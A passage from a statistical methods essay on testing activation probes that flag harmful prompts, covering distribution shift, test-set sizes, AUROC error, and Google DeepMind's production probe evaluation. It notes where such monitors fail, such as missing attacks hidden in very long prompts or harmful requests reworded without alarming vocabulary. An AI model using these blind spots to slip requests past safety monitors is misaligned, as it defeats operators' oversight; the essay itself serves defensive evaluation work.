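where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. But only the 16% of new harmful prompts that score above zero count as caught. Lowering the threshold to −1.67 would flag 1% of harmless prompts and catch 75% of the harmful ones. One report could therefore describe this probe as nearly perfect and another as a failure, and both would be correct.

Tsatsos measured such a shift, in which a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A deployer can correct part of this kind of shift by setting the threshold on harmless prompts from real traffic, which are easy to collect. Resetting the threshold wouldn't fix the probe that flagged a tenth of Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts, and a shift of this kind can't explain the drops in AUROC that Fomin and Tsatsos found.

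How much the new source differs from the old one also matters. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of short, direct commands, so moving from one to the other changes less than moving from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions to either. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while many Alpaca prompts are commands. A probe trained on that pair could learn to associate questions with harm and commands with safety, and would then classify most of AdvBench as harmless. *False Sense of Security* didn't test this explanation directly. It can't fully account for the results, because Dolly also contains many questions, and probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged only 5% to 11% of its prompts.

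The choice of harmless prompts may make the largest difference. Tsatsos's probes flagged almost no ordinary instructions, but about a third of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Testing on Alpaca alone would not have revealed these errors. How much they matter depends on how often dangerous-sounding prompts occur. If one harmless prompt in a hundred sounds dangerous, flagging 42% of those adds only 0.42 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. Such prompts could be common on a service for security researchers or doctors.

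Including alarming words in harmless prompts isn't enough to make a test hard. Llorente-Saguer's directions separated safe XSTest prompts from HarmBench more easily than they separated Alpaca from HarmBench. Tsatsos found XSTest harder, but used different models and took the harmful prompts from XSTest's own unsafe contrasts. Safe XSTest prompts are often short questions, so they differ from HarmBench commands in form as well as meaning. A test of meaning has to use harmful and harmless prompts of the same form, as Li and colleagues did for web pages with matched banners.

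### Three tests to run next

A text-only baseline is the easiest to add. The researcher trains one logistic regression on word counts and another on character sequences, using the same folds as the probe, and reports the better of the two. If it also gets nearly everything right, the pool is too easy to show what the activations contribute. The researcher should then test both the probe and the baseline on the same new source, because the probe's lead can shrink there, as it did on OR-Bench. Maruyama and Pace's result suggests also fitting the same probe on the activations of a randomly initialised copy of the model. If that also scores 0.9, most of the original score didn't require anything the model had learned.

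Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs a pool with several sources in each class. A researcher could build the 400-prompt example from four harmful and four harmless datasets, with 50 prompts from each. Holding out one dataset of each kind leaves 300 prompts for training and 100 for testing, and there are 16 possible combinations. Every test set then has both classes, so the researcher can calculate AUROC and the false-positive rate for each combination without pooling scores from different probes. It's even better if each source supplies both classes, because the source then no longer reveals the label.

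The held-out datasets must also be separate from the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the pool had exact duplicates in another dataset, and all of these were harmless. Researchers should remove such duplicates before testing and choose the layer and threshold without using the held-out sources.

The remaining test uses harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts written in the same style. XSTest and OR-Bench are ready-made sources. The false-positive rate on the harmless prompts should appear next to the rate on ordinary instructions, since averaging the two can hide errors caused by alarming words. The test should also include harmful requests rewritten without the usual alarming words, because a probe that relies on vocabulary will miss them.

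### A handful of sources is a small sample

Passing these tests on two or three new datasets doesn't show how well the probe will do on the next one. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the 105,000 prompts, with the datasets held fixed. For estimating performance on a new source, the sample size is closer to 17, because each dataset counts as one observation.

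Six of Fomin's datasets contain only harmful prompts. The Llama probes caught 42.8%, 55.8%, 71.4%, 79.4%, 90.8% and 98.9% of the prompts in these datasets, an average of 73%. If the six were a random sample of harmful sources, a 95% interval for the average would run from about 51% to 95%, and the share caught from any one new source could be almost anything. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because researchers don't pick public datasets at random and the six probes shared most of their training data.

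Suppose a researcher sets a minimum accuracy in advance and a probe reaches it on all three new sources tested. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the probe would fail on fewer than 63% of such sources, since 1 − 0.05^(1/3) is 0.63. Passing on all of ten sources would lower the limit to 26%. Testing thousands more prompts from the same three sources would give a more precise accuracy for each, but would not lower the 63% limit.

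## How many prompts does each claim need?

Fifty-nine prompts can be enough to show that a probe errs less than 5% of the time, but it takes nearly 3,000 to show that it errs less than 0.1% of the time. These test prompts are needed in addition to the training prompts, and a pool large enough to train a good probe can still be far too small to test one.

### Bounding an error rate

Suppose a researcher wants to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that a frozen probe's error rate is below a limit e. Rearranging the bound behind the rule of three gives the number of independent prompts that the probe must label without a mistake:

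n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), rounded up

The table also gives the sizes for a test that allows one or three errors.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,549 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |

A good probe is most likely to fail the smallest test in each row. For example, a probe with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing a test of 299 prompts with no errors allowed. Its chance of failing drops to 8% with 473 prompts and one allowed error, and to 1% with 773 prompts and three allowed errors.

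The researcher has to set the number of prompts and the number of errors allowed before the test. Someone who starts with 299 prompts, sees one error and then adds 174 more gives the probe two chances to pass. A probe with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Harmful and harmless prompts each need their own row of the table, and the two rows can differ. To show that a probe misses fewer than 1% of harmful prompts and flags fewer than 1% of harmless ones, a researcher needs to test it on 299 prompts of each class without an error, or 368 of each for 95% confidence in both claims at once. A deployer who can tolerate missing 5% of harmful prompts but flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones needs error-free results on 59 harmful prompts and 2,995 harmless ones, which are much easier to find.

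These counts assume independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the effective sample size is 5.5 times smaller, so the claim that needed 299 prompts now needs 1,645.

For a probe that makes plenty of errors, perhaps because the prompts come from a harder source, the researcher will usually want to know its accuracy to within some margin h. If the accuracy is likely to be near s, the normal approximation gives

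n = 1.96² s(1 − s) / h²

| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. The estimate of 73 prompts is slightly too low because the normal approximation is poor with so few errors. A Wilson interval requires 83.

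### Why false alarms set the demand

The number of false alarms for each harmful prompt depends on the false-positive rate (FPR) and on the share π of traffic that is harmful:

false alarms per harmful prompt = FPR × (1 − π) / π

In the running example, the probe flagged none of 200 harmless prompts, but its FPR could still be as high as 1.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an FPR of 1.5% would produce about 15 false alarms for every harmful prompt. Even if the probe caught every harmful prompt, only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

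| Harmful share of traffic | False alarms per harmful prompt still possible after 200 clean harmless prompts | Clean harmless prompts needed to limit this to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 149 | about 30,000 |

If harmful requests are half as common, a claim needs twice as many harmless test prompts but the same number of harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chooses thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare, while false alarms on legitimate security questions count only two fifths as much.

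The tolerable FPR also depends on what happens after an alarm. A probe that blocks users needs a very low FPR. If an alarm only sends the prompt to a larger classifier, an FPR of a few per cent may do little harm, and a few hundred harmless prompts may be enough to test it. Kramár and colleagues tried a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. A combined system like this has to be tested as a whole, because both classifiers can make the same mistake.

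### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

With 200 harmless prompts, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% FPR depends on very few of them. A 1% FPR allows two false alarms, so the threshold can go just above the third-highest harmless score. The 197 scores below that one don't affect the result.

Suppose the three highest harmless scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and 40 of the 200 harmful prompts score between 0.3 and 1.4. With the threshold just above 0.3, the probe catches all 40. If one of the other harmless prompts had scored 1.5, the threshold would have to rise to just above 1.4 to keep the number of false positives at two. The probe would then miss all 40, and its measured TPR would fall by 20 points.

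The threshold's real FPR is uncertain too. If a researcher sets a "1%" threshold at the third-highest score among 200 independent harmless prompts, so that two score above it, the real FPR averages 1.5%, with a 95% range of 0.3%–3.6%. It will therefore usually be higher than intended. With 5,000 harmless prompts and 50 allowed false alarms, the range narrows to 0.76%–1.32%.

The relative standard error of a small FPR is about one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. Two false alarms give a relative standard error of 71%, and a hundred give 10%. To know an FPR of around 1% to within a fifth of its value, a researcher needs about 10,000 harmless prompts.

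Evaluators accept this because AUROC can hide differences that matter at low false-positive rates, as it did for Llorente-Saguer's two methods. Sim and Park (2026) found the same in *Geometry-Lite* when they compared single-layer probes with a probe that combines evidence from all layers, across nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. The combined probe's average AUROC was only 0.014 higher than the best single-layer probe's, but it caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts at a 3% FPR and 6.4 points more at 5%. With 200 harmless prompts, a 5% FPR allows ten false alarms, so it is a more realistic operating point to report than 1%.

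### How precise an AUROC is

A widely used approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, needs only the AUROC itself (A) and the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts (n_H and n_N):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_H − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_H n_N)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random harmful prompts both score above the same harmless one, and Q₂ the probability that one harmful prompt scores above two harmless ones. These terms are necessary because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent.

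| AUROC | 40 per class | 200 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an AUROC of 1, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as the normal interval does at an accuracy of 100%. It is already unreliable at an AUROC of 0.99 with 40 prompts per class, because the 95% interval would extend to 1.012, above the maximum of 1.

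A binomial bound still works for a perfect AUROC. Pairing each of the 200 harmful prompts with a different harmless one, without looking at the scores, gives 200 independent pairs. If the true AUROC is A, the probability that the harmful prompt scores higher in every pair is A^200. A perfect AUROC requires all 40,000 possible pairs to be ranked correctly, so its probability can't be higher than A^200. If the true AUROC were below 0.985, a perfect result would therefore have less than a 5% chance. The same calculation for a fold of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts gives a lower bound of only 0.928. The "no errors" column of the first table gives the number of prompts needed per class for a given bound, such as 299 for a bound of 0.99.

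### Comparing two probes on the same prompts

When two probes label the same prompts, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Prompts that both probes get right or both get wrong can't show which probe is better, so McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant prompts, which one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let b be the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the probes were equally accurate, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is

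p = 2 × Σ (from i = 0 to min(b, c)) C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c)

with a maximum of 1. Five discordant prompts that all favour the same probe give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. So fewer than six can never reach the usual 0.05 level, however many prompts the researcher tested. If one discordant prompt goes the other way, the better probe needs eight in its favour, and if two do, it needs ten.

On the example pool of 400 prompts, a probe with no errors would be significantly more accurate than one with six errors, but not than one with five (98.75% accuracy). If the stronger of two probes is right on every prompt the weaker one gets right, plus another 1% of all prompts, a test needs about 930 prompts for a 90% chance of including at least six on which they differ.

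For this test, the researcher has to keep the label each probe gave to each prompt, because total error counts aren't enough. Suppose one probe makes eight errors and another makes twelve. If the second repeats all eight of the first's errors, the discordant prompts split 4 to 0 and p is 0.125. If the probes share no errors, the split is 12 to 8 and p is 0.50.

The test assumes that both probes are frozen and the prompts are independent. Six discordant prompts that are near-copies of each other are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. With cross-validation, both recipes should at least use the same folds, and even then the p-value is only approximate because the retrained probes share training data.

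### How many labels training needs

How many prompts a probe should be trained on is a separate question from these test sizes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements on training size. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten training-set sizes from 32 to a million labels. They trained every combination three times and tested each probe on 36,000 examples.

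They had to build their own datasets because public ones were unsuitable. On all 14 public safety datasets for which they could run the check, a classifier that used only words and ignored their order had an AUROC of at least 0.70, and sometimes 1.00. With just 32 labels, probes on a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on seven of the 14. Adding labels can't improve the score much on such datasets, so they can't be used to measure how many labels a harder problem would need.

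Wu and Wei's six datasets consist of minimal pairs, in which two examples share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks which home printer can produce passable banknotes, and the harmless prompt asks the same about stage money. The tasks include detecting harmful requests, jailbreaks, sycophancy and false statements.

They describe their results with a formula for the probe's error, E, which is 1 minus the AUROC. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels,

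E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

The floor E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. D₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from 0.5, the error of a random guess, to the floor. Both E(N) and D₀ depend on the model. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, doubling a model's size in the Qwen2.5 family multiplied the floor by 0.86. D₀ was about 8,200 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

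D₀ labels cover only half the distance to the floor. The formula implies that covering 90% takes nine times as many, or about 2,200 labels for the largest model and 74,000 for the smallest. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 320 labels, as in one training fold of the running example, the fitted constants give an AUROC of only about 0.58. This figure is rough, since the formula is typically off by about 0.03 on these models, but it is far below the perfect score that 320 labels produce on an easy pool.

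These numbers come from the true-or-false task and a probe that reads every token at every layer. The constants are different for harmful requests. A logistic regression on the last token at one layer also needs fewer labels to get close to its own floor. On Qwen2.5-32B, it beat the larger probe up to about 9,100 labels, so it is probably the better starting point for someone with 400 prompts.

The test examples were built the same way as the training examples, so the results don't show how many labels a probe needs to work on prompts from another source. A large test set may also contain less information than its size suggests. The 36,000 jailbreak test examples come from only 1,800 pairs of requests, each in ten different wrappers. When a language model checked the labels of the harmful requests and their twins, it questioned 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the supposedly harmful request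 seemed mild or unclear. If even a small part of those labels are wrong, no number of test prompts can establish an error rate below 0.1%, because the labels have to be more accurate than the claim.

### Which training prompts to add

A researcher can expand a training set with more prompts of the same kind or with new kinds of prompts. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* tested both for three concepts: high-stakes situations, failures to follow instructions, and harmful replies by the assistant (not harmful prompts from the user). Language models wrote most of the training samples, and the main probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B.

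The probes for harmful replies improved little after relatively few training samples. When the training data covered each kind of test conversation, cutting the training set from 590 samples to 80 lowered their average AUROC by 0.013 to 0.055, depending on which language model wrote the samples. The median number of samples needed for half of the total improvement was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

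Most of the difference came from how much training on one kind of conversation helped a probe with the others. When probes were trained and tested on a single kind, they typically needed only 7 to 17 samples to reach half their improvement, whichever concept they were detecting. Training on one kind of high-stakes situation also helped a probe recognise others, but training on one kind of instruction failure helped much less, so the probe had to learn each kind almost separately.

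The study turns this into a test that needs no deployment data. The researcher divides the training pool into K kinds, trains a probe on one kind at a time and measures the average AUROC, T, on the others. The number of mixed samples needed to match one sample of the right kind is then roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With four kinds and a T of 0.86, as in the generated data on harmful replies, R is about 1.8. If T is 0.5, nothing carries over between kinds, so R is 4 and each kind needs its full share of prompts. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for most test sets, so it is only a rough guide for budgeting.

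A probe's performance can level off well below the best it could reach. With 590 generated samples, the probes for harmful replies had average AUROCs of 0.857 to 0.907, whereas probes trained on the test distributions reached at least 0.984. More samples from the same generator would have done little to close that gap. On two of the three smaller models in the study, however, probes for harmful replies were still improving at 590 samples.

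These figures are much lower than Wu and Wei's thousands of labels, but the two studies measured different tasks, and the minimal pairs are deliberately hard. A researcher can't safely rely on either number, so they should plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training prompts. *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves* (2022) fits a smooth, never-decreasing curve to results from repeated splits at several training sizes. The slope at the full sample size indicates whether more samples would help. The curve can also show how many prompts the researcher can move from the training set to the test set without losing much accuracy.

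Learning curves from small pools can mislead. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012), Beleites and colleagues trained classifiers on small sets of spectra from biological cells. They tested each classifier both on the few spectra left out in cross-validation and on a much larger reference set of 350 to 540 spectra. Even the average over repeated cross-validation didn't reliably reproduce the true shape of the learning curve, and the reference sets could still add noticeable noise.

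If the learning curve for the example pool is flat at 100% from 40 to 320 training prompts, that shows only that the pool is easy. Testing the same probes on a few hundred prompts from another source leaves room for accuracy to rise, and a steady rise would be a reason to collect more training prompts.

### How Google tests a production probe

Kramár and colleagues used far more prompts for testing than for training. They list 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Their main test for false positives alone has 33,132 harmless prompts. If a probe flagged none of them, we could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.01%. The probe they selected flagged 0.7%, and if the prompts are independent, that estimate is accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

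To keep the sources of error apart, they ran separate tests on ordinary prompts, legitimate security questions, long documents, conversations, known jailbreaks and attacks that a language model rewrote as stories. They chose the threshold on validation prompts that differed from the test prompts in kind as well as in wording. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all about coding.

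A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Testing thousands more short attacks would have made the 14% estimate more precise without revealing the failure on long prompts, so each kind of prompt needed a separate test. To avoid leakage, the team also excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts from the clean test set because they contained requests that were also in the short training data.

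Even at this scale, some claims depend on few prompts. The published FPRs for harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this test had only 61 conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then correspond to seven false alarms, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are variations on at most 918 attacks, so they aren't 17,108 independent tests.

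The paper's error bars for probes also cover only part of the uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Their intervals show how much the result might change with another 100 seeds, but not with other test prompts. The intervals for the language-model classifiers do cover the choice of test prompts, and those classifiers have no seeds to vary. The team expected seeds to matter more than the choice of test prompts at their sample sizes. But with 400 prompts and a logistic regression that gives the same probe every time, the choice of prompts matters far more.

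### A procedure for someone with 400 prompts

A researcher who has not yet used the scores to make choices can set aside 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, taking whole families and preferably whole sources, and do everything else with the remaining 280. If the final probe makes no errors on the 120 held-out prompts, and those prompts are independent, the researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate on harmful prompts is below 5%, and likewise for harmless prompts.

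If the researcher has already used results from all 400 prompts to choose the layer, the threshold or the prompts themselves, setting some aside now won't produce an unbiased test. It's better to use the whole pool for training and cross-validation and collect new prompts for testing.

| Test prompts to collect | Number | What a test without errors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from real traffic | 3,000 | False alarms on less than 0.1% of ordinary prompts |
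| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 300 | False alarms on less than 1% of such prompts |
| Harmful prompts from five new sources | 60 from each | Less than 5% missed for each source, and about 1% for the mix |

The traffic sample is the largest but takes the least labelling. Nearly all of it is harmless, so the researcher only has to read the prompts that the probe flags and count the false alarms. This doesn't work for counting missed harmful prompts, because the researcher would have to look for them among thousands of unflagged ones. Testing for misses requires prompts from sources that collect harmful ones deliberately. If the budget is tight, the traffic sample should come first, followed by harmful prompts from new sources.

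With those prompts in hand, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the highest acceptable rates of missed prompts and false alarms, along with the number of errors that the test allows.
2. Group near-copies, remove any test prompt that also appears in the pool, and have a second person check a sample of the labels.
3. Choose the layer and regularisation by cross-validation within the pool, then train the final probe on all 400 prompts.
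4. Set the threshold on a separate sample of harmless traffic, and freeze it together with the weights.
5. Run the probe and a text-only baseline once on each test set.
6. If the probe fails on one kind of prompt, add training prompts of that kind and collect a new test set before testing again.

The write-up should give the number of errors and the number of prompts for each class and source, with a bound for each. It should also state how many families the prompts form, how many settings the researcher tried and where the threshold came from. It should report the cross-validation score as a result on the original pool.

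Suppose the probe flags 6 of the 3,000 ordinary prompts, all of them harmless, and misses 9 of the 300 harmful prompts from new sources. The researcher can report an FPR of 0.2% (one-sided 95% upper bound 0.39%) and, for that mix of sources, a miss rate of 3% (upper bound 5.2%). If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a deployer should expect about two false alarms for each harmful prompt and plan for up to four.
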